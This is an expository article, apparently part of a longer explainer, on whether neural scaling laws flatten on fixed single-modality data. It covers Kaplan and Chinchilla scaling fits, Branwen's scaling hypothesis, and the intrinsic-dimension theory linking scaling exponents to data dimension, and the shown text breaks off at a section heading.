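# Do scaling laws saturate on static, single-modality data? The dimensionality argument about the limits of scale

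## The claim and the terms it uses

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to training experiments to predict how a machine-learning model's error falls as model size, training data and computing power increase. Most describe language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The laws gave developers a quantitative reason to build bigger models, and some researchers concluded that bigger models using the same method could achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a human's.

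Critics of that conclusion point to the data. Most of the curves come from a static dataset, a corpus that someone recorded before training and that nothing the model does can change. The corpus is usually also unimodal, meaning that it holds one kind of data, such as text only. On the critics' view, curves of this sort either flatten or keep falling without reaching the structure that general intelligence needs. Different critics hold different parts of this, and no one version counts as the standard one. It splits into four premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

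1. The curves flatten: past some scale, a bigger model barely lowers the error.
2. They flatten because the data are fixed, and not because of a weak architecture or a badly chosen training procedure.
3. A single modality omits structure that general intelligence requires, however much of that modality a model sees.
4. Falling prediction error does not amount to general intelligence.

The premises about flattening and fixed data claim that, beyond some point, more scale brings almost no improvement. The fixed-data premise gives a reason for the flattening, so it fails if the curves do not flatten, but they could also flatten for some other reason. The premises about modality and prediction error concern what scaling can ultimately achieve, and they could hold even if every curve kept falling as predicted. Evidence that error is still falling as predicted therefore answers only the first two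 premises, and evidence that text leaves something out does not show that any curve flattens. The four premises are easy to confuse because "scaling has hit a wall" can express any of them.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and $N$ is how many there are. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits text, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the usual kind of language model, $C \approx 6ND$, because training uses about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Choosing the model's size and the length of training therefore also determines the compute.

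Loss is the error that scaling laws predict. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Averaging this over text that the model did not train on gives the cross-entropy loss, $L$, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A loss of $L$ nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among $e^L$ equally likely tokens, so a loss of 2.8 corresponds to about 16 tokens. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because writers have choices about what comes next.

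A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If loss is proportional to $1/N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, then ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-\alpha}$, whatever the model's initial size. The scaling exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast loss falls as parameters are added. Halving the loss takes ten times the parameters when $\alpha = 0.3$ and about nine thousand times when $\alpha = 0.076$. One line of theory ties the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which is why dimension matters to the dispute.

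### The experiments behind the formula

The historical exponent of 0.076 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The training data was 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted separate power laws for parameters, data and compute, each for cases where the others were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes from these small exponents that each doubling of model size or data reduces the loss by only a few percent.

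These power laws have no floor, so taken literally, they imply that loss approaches zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in the range they tested, but they expected it eventually because natural language is partly unpredictable. They also noticed that their formulas contradict each other far beyond the sizes they tested, where the compute curve falls below the lowest loss the data curve allows. The curves cross at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though these numbers are uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in natural-language data. The paper that presents the scaling laws therefore also contains a version of the saturation claim.

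Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one fixed training length and schedule for all models, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

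To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence that a shortage of data had limited performance more than a shortage of parameters, although Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of runs at large scale.

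They summed up their runs in a formula that has since become the usual way to write a scaling law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the irreducible loss, which an ideal predictor would still suffer because the text itself is partly unpredictable.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained model with $N$ parameters falls short of the ideal predictor.
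- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for finite training, since the model has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.
- $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink.

The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that scale can still remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 describes the whole loss, while 0.34 describes only part of the loss above the floor, so the larger number doesn't show that scaling had become far more effective.

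Some of these numbers are less certain than their decimals suggest. $E$ is extrapolated from the fitted curve, not measured. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit of the same formula to C4, a different web corpus, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ forced to be equal. The fit gave an exponent of 0.353 and a floor of about 1.87. $E$ depends on which text a model predicts and on how software splits that text into tokens, so 1.69 is not a constant of the English language. The equal-growth rule is also approximate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so it stays constant only if the exponents match. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio would rise by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute.

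### Three things people call saturation

For example, suppose the floor $E$ is 1.8, the data are unlimited and so add no penalty, and a model starts with a reducible loss of 1.0 and $\alpha = 0.3$. Each tenfold increase in parameters then multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.3}$, or about one half.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last step | Equally likely options |
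|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 1.00 | 2.80 | – | 16 |
| ×10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 10 |
| ×100 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 0.25 | 8 |
| ×1,000 | 0.13 | 1.93 | 0.13 | 7 |

The shrinking gains are diminishing returns, which every power law of this kind has at every scale. Nothing about the model or the data changed between the first step and the last. On linear axes, the total loss appears to flatten wherever the plot starts, so a flattening curve is weak evidence for the flattening premise. Better evidence would be a large model whose loss is clearly higher than the fit to smaller models predicted.

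The word "saturation" fits a model near the floor, $E$, because further scale brings almost nothing there. After three steps, the model in the table is 0.13 nats above $E$, and no increase in $N$ can lower its loss by more than that. But a model at the floor predicts as well as possible, so it would be odd to call reaching it a failure. Closing a small remaining gap could still matter. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a random string of tokens to every text, which would raise the loss by a constant without making the real material harder. They suggested that small decreases in the distance from such a noise floor could mark large improvements in quality.

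A finite corpus also puts a ceiling on performance. If $D$ stays fixed while $N$ grows without limit, the size penalty disappears but the data penalty stays, so the loss settles at $E + B/D^{\beta}$. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values and Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the data penalty is about 0.25, and even an infinitely large model would stop at a loss of about 1.94. The formula gives roughly the same loss for Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but more than four times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had observed the effect directly. On a small enough dataset, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit, fitting the training text at the expense of new text.

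The fixed-data premise describes this last kind of saturation, which, unlike $E$, shifts when someone adds data. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't establish how far developers can shift it by training on the same text repeatedly, because the runs behind the formula stayed within a single pass over the corpus.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is the best-known statement of the view that the critics oppose. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. He had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but they did not. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and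 data at once. A few pioneers of neural networks had long held this idea, and with GPT-3 it seemed to be working.

Branwen uses the loss to explain why learning to predict text should lead to intelligence. The loss here is in bits per character, not the nats per token used above. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to predict a character. Letter frequencies alone bring that down to about 5, and spelling and vocabulary to between 3 and 4. By about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, progress gets harder and the gains become tiny. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Humans reach about 0.7. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between a model and humans comes from everything the model still gets wrong about causes, physical objects and people's intentions,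 so closing it requires intelligence.

If Branwen is right, diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in ability. But he acknowledged that the training signal for reasoning might need more text than exists, or that a model might spend its capacity on surface facts and saturate at a poor level. These risks are close to the critics' premises. He also described GPT-3's training data as "a single impoverished modality" and said intelligence comes from diverse experience at scale. The objection about a single modality therefore applies to the narrower claim that text alone is enough, which his hypothesis does not depend on.

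The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the hypothesis differently. Their weak form holds that loss falls as a power law of compute. Their strong form adds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. (Branwen uses "weak" to mean that researchers must still find the right algorithms for each part of the mind one at a time.) Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak form is falsifiable, since it would be refuted if loss stopped falling, whereas the strong form does not predict which abilities will appear or when. They add that the weak form is uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss for its supposed link to ability.

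The distinction is useful, but the weak form is harder to refute than they suggest. If the formula contains a floor, a new fit can always absorb a bend in the curve by raising $E$. A real test has to fit the formula to smaller runs and then, without refitting, compare its prediction with a larger run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes such a test on Hoffmann and colleagues' original data. The formula fit the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widened. This is evidence against long extrapolations by either side, but it does not show that scale stops helping. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's own version is also too narrow, because it puts the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, which excludes Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, 0.050.

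### What counts as general intelligence

Whether falling loss leads to general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined, and the parties do not agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, collects the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of researchers often define it as machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Other definitions require a system to form and pursue complex goals on its own. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a psychological measure that scores models on ten domains of human cognition against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term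 memory among the weakest areas.

The choice of definition affects both the forecasts and the argument. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher forecast machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues themselves use the economic definition. Under that definition, a system trained on text could qualify while understanding only as much of the physical world as its work required, which makes the modality premise harder to defend. A definition that requires independent goals, or a memory that builds up over years, supports the critics, because a model could reach the lowest possible next-token prediction loss on a fixed corpus without having either.

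## How the dimension of the data sets the rate of improvement

One reason to expect scaling to stall is the curse of dimensionality. The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a model can assume only that a function's value hardly changes within a small cell, it needs at least one example from every cell to learn the function. Ten divisions per axis give 10 cells on a line, 100 in a square, 1,000 in a cube and a trillion in twelve dimensions. Even two divisions per axis give about $10^{301}$ cells in 1,000 dimensions.

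Samadi and Schuppert (2025), in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*, use this argument against foundation models, large general-purpose models trained on very broad data. Their main example is intensive care, where a patient's condition depends on many interacting organs and hospitals rarely have records of a closely similar case. They argue that learning arbitrary structure in about 1,000 dimensions would take far more data than the internet holds, even at coarse resolution. As dimensions increase, the distances between all pairs of points also tend towards the same value, which makes it hard to identify similar cases to base predictions on. They conclude that continuing to add similar data will lead to a "saturation phase", where spending twice as much on learning capacity makes models only slightly better.

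The paper gives no scaling curve that shows this phase. Its experiment instead compares how quickly two systems adapt when a patient's blood oxygen starts behaving differently. A network of small specialised models recovered its forecasting accuracy in about 10 minutes, while a single model, which was not a foundation model, took about 200.

The argument also has an exception that covers most of the disputed cases. The grid calculation applies to arbitrary functions over the whole space, but Samadi and Schuppert accept that real data are clustered. They say that to generate a video of a walk through New York, a model only has to interpolate within a small, effectively low-dimensional subset of all possible videos. They also attribute progress in language to a good match between the structure of language and the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The curse of dimensionality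 therefore depends on how many directions the data vary in, which can be far fewer than the number of coordinates used to record them.

### Intrinsic dimension

A point on the Earth's surface has three coordinates in space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate it, so the surface has an intrinsic dimension of two. Machine-learning data may also have fewer intrinsic dimensions than coordinates. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, uses 3,072 numbers per image, but almost all combinations of those numbers produce meaningless speckle. Photographs occupy a much smaller region. The relevant features lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which researchers call the data manifold.

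*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) presents the main theory linking this surface to scaling. In this theory, the manifold depends on the task as well as the data, because a classifier needs only the features that separate its classes, and a language model needs only those that help predict the next token. The architecture may also affect the dimension.

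To test a theory about $d$, researchers have to measure $d$ independently of the scaling curve. Sharma and Kaplan run examples through a trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before its output. They then divide each example's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. The fraction of examples for which this ratio is below $\mu$ should be $1 - \mu^{-d}$. In two dimensions, this means half the examples have a second neighbour at least 41% farther away than the first, but in 20 dimensions that figure falls to 3.5%. The method works fairly well up to about 20 dimensions, but beyond that it is less reliable and usually underestimates $d$.

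Principal component analysis, a more familiar method, would give the wrong dimension here because it finds the straight directions along which data vary most. Sharma and Kaplan (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the journal version of their paper, that it finds three directions of equal variance for points on a sphere, whose surface has only two dimensions.

### From small cells to an exponent

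The derivation starts with a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A model approximates the function by dividing the cube into small cells and fitting a simple function in each.

1. Cells of side $s$ fill the cube when there are $N = s^{-d}$ of them. With a fixed number of parameters per cell, $N$ also measures the size of the model. Turning the formula round gives $s = N^{-1/d}$.
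2. Suppose the model uses one constant value per cell. If the function's slope has a limit, the function can differ from its value at the centre of the cell by at most an amount proportional to $s$. The squared error is then proportional to $s^2$, or $N^{-2/d}$.
3. Suppose instead that the model fits a sloping, linear piece in each cell. A smooth function departs from its tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, so the error is proportional to $s^2$ and the squared error to $s^4$. Since $s = N^{-1/d}$,

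$$L(N) \propto N^{-4/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}.$$

The 4 therefore comes from how well the pieces fit and from squaring the error, and other choices give a different number. *Neural Scaling Laws by Data Manifold Dimensions* (Liu, 2023) states the general rule that if the pieces are polynomials of degree $k$ and the loss is the error raised to the power $p$, the exponent is $p(k+1)/d$. Linear pieces ($k = 1$) and squared error ($p = 2$) give $4/d$ again.

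Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Language models use cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the exponent stays the same because the extra cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the prediction error when predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. Cross-entropy has a floor, so the theory describes only the reducible loss, which is the part above that floor.

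Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the step from cells to networks is a conjecture. It assumes that a network maps its data onto a manifold of dimension $d$ and uses extra parameters to divide that manifold more finely. A network can produce many more linear pieces than it has parameters, but they argue that the number of parameters still sets its capacity because the network cannot adjust all the pieces independently.

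If the conjecture holds, it gives a price for progress. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the parameters, which is $2^{d/4}$.

| Intrinsic dimension $d$ | Exponent $4/d$ | Parameters needed to halve reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 times | 68% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times | 37% |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700 times | 16% |
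| 90 | 0.044 | about 5.9 million times | 10% |

The last two rows are in the range that researchers discuss for language models, and a dimension of 53 would produce Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the required parameters by the same factor. At $d = 20$ that factor is 32, so cutting the reducible loss to a quarter takes $32 \times 32$, or about 1,000, times the parameters.

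### Why 4/d is only a lower bound

The derivation puts an upper bound on the error, which limits how slowly the loss can fall, so $\alpha$ should be at least about $4/d$. The loss falls at that rate when the function is generic, meaning it has no special simplicity. A linear function of 50 variables is an extreme exception, because a single linear piece fits it exactly.

A more realistic exception is a problem that splits into parts. Suppose the data manifold is a product, in which each example combines a point from each of several smaller manifolds, and the loss is a sum of separate losses on them. A network can then handle each part with its own group of units and combine the results in the last layer. The part with the largest dimension improves most slowly, so it eventually determines the exponent:

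$$\alpha \approx \frac{4}{\max(d_1, d_2, \ldots)}.$$

For example, ten independent parts with eight dimensions each have 80 dimensions in total. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times as many parameters if the network had to treat them as one generic problem, but takes only four times as many if the network treats them separately.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by building target functions from groups of inputs. With two groups of three inputs, the measured dimension was 5.52, but $4/\alpha$ was only 2.46. A third group of three raised the dimension to 7.29 and left $4/\alpha$ almost unchanged, at 2.66. With one group of three and one of six, the dimension was 7.86 and $4/\alpha$ was 5.76. The total dimension clearly predicts the wrong rate. The largest group predicts it better, but only roughly, since a group of three on its own gave a $4/\alpha$ of 3.3.

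This weakens any argument that learning about the world is infeasible because it has too many variables. The number of variables matters only if they interact so closely that no model can learn them in parts. Samadi and Schuppert's interacting organs may be such a case, but the researchers would have to show this for the problem in question, and a large number of variables is not enough evidence.

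### How well the prediction holds

The cleanest evidence comes from artificial problems, where experimenters can choose the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan created "teacher" networks with random weights, whose output depended on between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate each teacher, using fresh examples throughout so that data never ran short. The measured dimension was close to $4/\alpha$. In the journal version, a straight-line fit gives a factor of 4.08 with cross-entropy and 3.9 with squared error. The number of inputs matched $4/\alpha$ less well, with factors of 5.6 and 5.28 respectively. Either the method underestimates the dimension, or random teachers don't use all their inputs in a fully generic way.

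They also changed the loss. When the error is raised to the power $p$, the theory predicts $\alpha = 2p/d$, and students of a teacher with about seven dimensions matched this prediction. This is a stronger test than agreement with the factor of 4, because the theory also predicts how the factor changes with $p$.

The evidence from real images is more mixed. For small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan measured 17 dimensions, and $4/\alpha$ was 17.8 based on the test loss but 14.2 based on the training loss. Even the smallest networks overfitted a little, which makes the exponent uncertain. Trends on three other image collections were less clear. When Liu repeated the work with 20 networks of about 5,000 to 115,000 parameters, the CIFAR-10 slope was close to the prediction for 17 dimensions, but the results on artificial data were messier than the original ones.

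Other researchers had used more powerful networks on CIFAR-10 and found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. These numbers also fit $4/d$, although Sharma and Kaplan say that a clean comparison isn't possible. If the comparison is right, halving the loss on the same images took 4 times the parameters with a better architecture, instead of about 19 times. The exponent would then depend on the network as well as the data, and a low exponent would be weak evidence that the data are the cause. Sharma and Kaplan expect architecture to make only a modest difference, because very different language-model architectures have similar exponents. But they also predict that the best architectures will be those that achieve the smallest $d$.

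### The same rule for data

A fixed corpus limits the number of training examples but not the number of parameters, so the dispute also needs a version of the theory for dataset size. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, 2021) provides one. If a model is large enough to fit all $D$ of its training examples exactly, its error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training example, which shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$ on a $d$-dimensional manifold.

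A theorem limits the loss to at most a constant times $D^{-1/d}$ if neither the true function nor the model changes too abruptly. The typical loss should fall faster, because the loss is flat at its minimum, the correct answer, so small errors increase it very little. If the linear approximation between examples is accurate, the leading term scales as the fourth power of the distance, and the loss falls as $D^{-4/d}$. Bahri and colleagues expect this rate in general but do not prove it.

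Under this rule, the third column of the table also applies to the number of training examples. Halving the reducible loss in 20 dimensions takes 32 times the data when only data is limiting. If parameters and data must both grow 32-fold, compute grows about 1,000-fold, because it is proportional to their product. A fixed corpus is therefore more restrictive in high dimensions, where the next useful improvement may need many times more text than anyone has collected, even though the power law still holds.

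Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling resolution-limited, because the model improves by resolving finer detail on the manifold. They contrast it with variance-limited scaling, which appears when one resource is fixed and the other is plentiful. The loss then approaches a plateau, and the remaining gap to that plateau comes from random variation, either between samples of data or between randomly initialised networks.

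| What grows | What limits the model | Regime | How the loss behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample data | Model size | Resolution-limited | Falls with an exponent of about $4/d$ |
| Data, with a very large model | Amount of data | Resolution-limited | Falls with an exponent of about $4/d$ |
| Data, with a small fixed model | Model size | Variance-limited | Gap to the plateau shrinks as $1/D$ |
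| Network width, with a small fixed dataset | Amount of data | Variance-limited | Gap to the plateau shrinks as 1/width |

In the variance-limited regime the exponent is 1, whatever the dimension. Doubling the width of an already very wide network on a fixed dataset halves what width can still gain, and the plateau soon arrives. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 across several image datasets, architectures and losses. (Width is the number of units per layer, and the number of parameters grows roughly as its square.)

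A loss curve can flatten for two reasons. High-dimensional data makes loss fall slowly over a long range, while a shortage of the resource that isn't being scaled makes it quickly approach a plateau. This plateau is saturation, but adding the scarce resource lowers it.

Bahri and colleagues found that the data exponents followed $4/d$ for artificial problems with two to nine inputs, but they describe the relation as "less clear" for standard image datasets. Two further experiments support the general idea that the input data determine the rate of improvement. Grouping the 100 classes of a larger image collection into fewer, broader ones did not visibly change the exponent, whereas adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly affected it. The grouping result suggests that networks learn the structure of the images themselves, not just the features that their labels require.

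### A model in which the law comes to an end

In the cell argument, a model with enough parameters and data can always divide the manifold more finely, so the argument gives no point at which improvement stops. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) study a simpler system whose data contain a finite amount of structure, which lets them work out what happens when a model has learned all of it.

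The dimensionality argument starts from the spectrum of the data. Any collection of images or text vectors varies along a set of independent patterns, and the spectrum lists how much variation each pattern accounts for, from largest to smallest. In both CIFAR-10 and a collection of Wikipedia articles, the spectrum follows a power law over a few orders of magnitude, with the $i$-th pattern accounting for variation proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$. No gap separates the important patterns from noise, so learning one more pattern always helps a little.

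In their model, each example has $M$ hidden features with a spectrum of this form, and the correct answer is a random weighted sum of them all. The learner sees $N$ random mixtures of the hidden features and fits the answers to $D$ examples by linear regression. To a good approximation, it can learn about as many patterns as the smaller of $N$ and $D$ allows. Call that number $n$. The loss comes from the patterns that remain:

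$$L \propto \sum_{i=n+1}^{M} \frac{1}{i^{1+\alpha}} \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{M^{\alpha}}.$$

When $M$ is much larger than $n$, the last term hardly matters and the loss follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$. If $D$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, $n$ stops growing and the loss plateaus. Each new example reveals roughly one more pattern, and the learner needs one more parameter to represent it. Increasing parameters and data together is therefore best, which agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

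The spectrum also connects this model to the geometry of cells. Bahri and colleagues point out that the spectrum of a sufficiently smooth function on a $d$-dimensional manifold must fall off at some minimum rate, which is slower for larger $d$. For generic functions, this makes the spectral exponent $\alpha$ proportional to $1/d$. Maloney and colleagues found the same inverse relation in simulated data, but with a constant of about 12 instead of 4. Their result supports the link between dimension and rate more than it supports the exact formula.

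The power law ends when $n$ reaches $M$. In the simulations without noise, the loss then dropped rapidly to zero because nothing remained to learn. With random noise in the training answers, the loss kept falling as $1/D$ once both $N$ and $D$ exceeded $M$. This would be slower than before for an exponent above 1, but language and image models have exponents below 1, so they would improve faster. Maloney and colleagues caution that this kind of noise may not be a suitable assumption for models that learn by predicting their own data. Even so, the result shows that the loss need not plateau, as critics expect it to, once a model has exhausted the structure in a dataset.

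In a different version of the model, Maloney and colleagues gave a wide nonlinear network a limited number of inputs, each a mixture of the hidden features. The loss stopped improving once there were more examples than inputs, because the inputs had lost information that the answers depended on and further processing could not recover it. But on real images of handwritten sevens and nines, which have 784 pixels each, the loss kept falling well beyond 784 examples. Missing variables can therefore stop progress, but having few inputs does not by itself show that anything important is missing.

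In the simulations, the intrinsic dimension depended on $\alpha$ but not on $M$, so the rate of improvement did not determine where improvement ended. Two datasets could have the same dimension and scaling exponent, yet one could run out of structure at a thousand examples and the other at a trillion. Nobody had measured $M$ for language when Maloney and colleagues wrote, and they asked experimenters to try.

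### High dimension makes progress slow but long-lasting

In the cell argument, doubling the resolution along every direction takes $2^d$ times the parameters. If a model can improve its resolution by some fixed factor before it reaches a floor, a higher dimension $d$ spreads that improvement over a much larger range of model sizes. Sharma and Kaplan therefore predict that the logarithm of $N_{\max}$, the size of the largest model that still follows the power law, grows in proportion to $d$.

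For instance, suppose the reducible loss can fall by a factor of 100 before something else limits it. The number of parameters must then grow by a factor of $100^{d/4}$, which is 10,000 in 8 dimensions and ten billion in 20. The power law covers a much wider range of model sizes in higher dimensions because each increase in size reduces the loss by less.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction in their teacher-student experiments, but the test is weak. Their artificial data had no noise, so the loss had no floor. They chose a loss of 0.006 as a substitute and estimated how large a student would have to be to reach it. The required size grew as predicted, but for some teachers they had to extrapolate the fitted curve. Once the exponent is known to be about $4/d$, the size at which the curve reaches a fixed loss follows largely by arithmetic. They also looked at where the students stopped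 following the power law, but those endpoints seemed to come from training failures or limited numerical precision.

Dimension alone therefore predicts how much scale an improvement requires, but not early saturation. The marginal gains that Samadi and Schuppert expect in their saturation phase could be ordinary diminishing returns, because with 53 dimensions each doubling of the parameters, including the first, lowers the reducible loss by only about 5%. Critics can still reasonably argue that developers will run out of money or data before they reach a useful level of performance, but to support this they need figures for budgets, the supply of data and how much loss matters, which the dimension doesn't provide.

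The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover Samadi and Schuppert's concern about a patient whose combination of problems has never occurred before. A model can keep improving on familiar cases exactly as the scaling curve predicts while its performance on that patient remains unknown.

Sharma and Kaplan give three reasons why a power law in model size might still break down. Two of them, finite data and entropy, appear in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as the data penalty and $E$.

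The manifold might also have a "pancake-like" structure, broad in some directions and very thin in others. A small model with coarse cells can ignore the thin directions. Once a model is large enough that its cells are as small as the manifold is thick, it can improve only by dividing the thin directions too. Suppose there are eight broad directions of length 1 and ten thin ones of length 0.1. At about 100 million cells, the effective dimension would begin to rise from 8 towards 18. Halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the parameters at dimension 8 and about 23 times at dimension 18.

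Near this transition, the curve could appear to approach its floor. Small models would leave an almost constant error from the directions they did not capture, and someone fitting a curve to those models could mistake that error for irreducible loss. Larger models would improve again, but more slowly than the original exponent predicted. The data would therefore cause a real bend in the curve, as the flattening premise requires, but not complete saturation. Sharma and Kaplan did not test this idea. In the networks they measured, the intrinsic dimension rose by only about 10% from the smallest to the largest, so if their data had such thin directions, the models were probably too small to reveal them.

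## Whether dimension explains the scaling of language models

On artificial problems, the scaling exponent followed the measured dimension closely and the number of inputs less closely. Sharma and Kaplan found that this was partly because random teacher networks often compute simpler functions than the theory assumes. In a test with up to nine inputs, they generated 5,000 teachers and kept the one that straight lines fitted worst. The factor linking the number of inputs to $1/\alpha$ then fell from about 5.5 to 4.6, closer to the predicted 4.

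The dimensionality argument is harder to test on language because nobody can choose the dimension of text. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 under the $4/d$ rule, but estimates of dimension are fairly accurate only up to about 20.

### Measuring the dimension of text

The nearest-neighbour estimator treats each text's activations as a point and divides the distance to the point's second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. This ratio depends on the dimension because, on a $d$-dimensional surface, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. The density of the points cancels out, but it must stay roughly constant between a point and its nearest neighbours. In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the two distances are almost equal. The median ratio is 1.10 in 7 dimensions, 1.013 in 53 and 1.008 in 90. To tell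 53 dimensions from 90, the method has to detect a difference of about half a percent in the median ratio.

Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of activations in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts. This is a small sample for measuring a high dimension, since cutting a 14-dimensional cube in half along every axis gives more than 16,000 cells. The final layer, which the model uses to predict the next token, had a measured dimension of at least 90.

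This result is consistent with the theory, because $4/d$ is only a lower bound on the exponent. With 90 dimensions the exponent should be at least 0.044, and the measured value is 0.076. But any dimension above 53 would also have been consistent with the theory. Sharma and Kaplan said they would have been more excited to find equality, and they did not know why the numbers differed. Text might have special structure that makes it easier to learn than its dimension suggests. Transformers also add each layer's output to the previous one, which may superimpose several manifolds and inflate the measured dimension.

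The first attention layer gave a better match, with a dimension between 50 and 80. Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as support, because activations that early do not isolate the features that matter for predicting the next token. They were right, since a theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose the layer after seeing the results.

The choice of texts mattered even more. The dimension was about 7 when they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead of one token from each of many texts. They concluded that a single intrinsic dimension may not describe text well. A passage usually keeps to one subject and style, so its points vary in far fewer ways than points from unrelated documents. The measured dimension therefore depends on how widely the researcher samples.

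The estimator's errors depend on the shape of the data. On points scattered through a cube, it underestimated high dimensions, probably because points near the edges have fewer neighbours. On a torus, a doughnut-like surface without edges, it stayed reasonably accurate up to about 100 dimensions. Nobody knows which of these shapes a language model's activations resemble more, so the estimator's errors on them are hard to bound.

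### The exponent depends on the assumed floor

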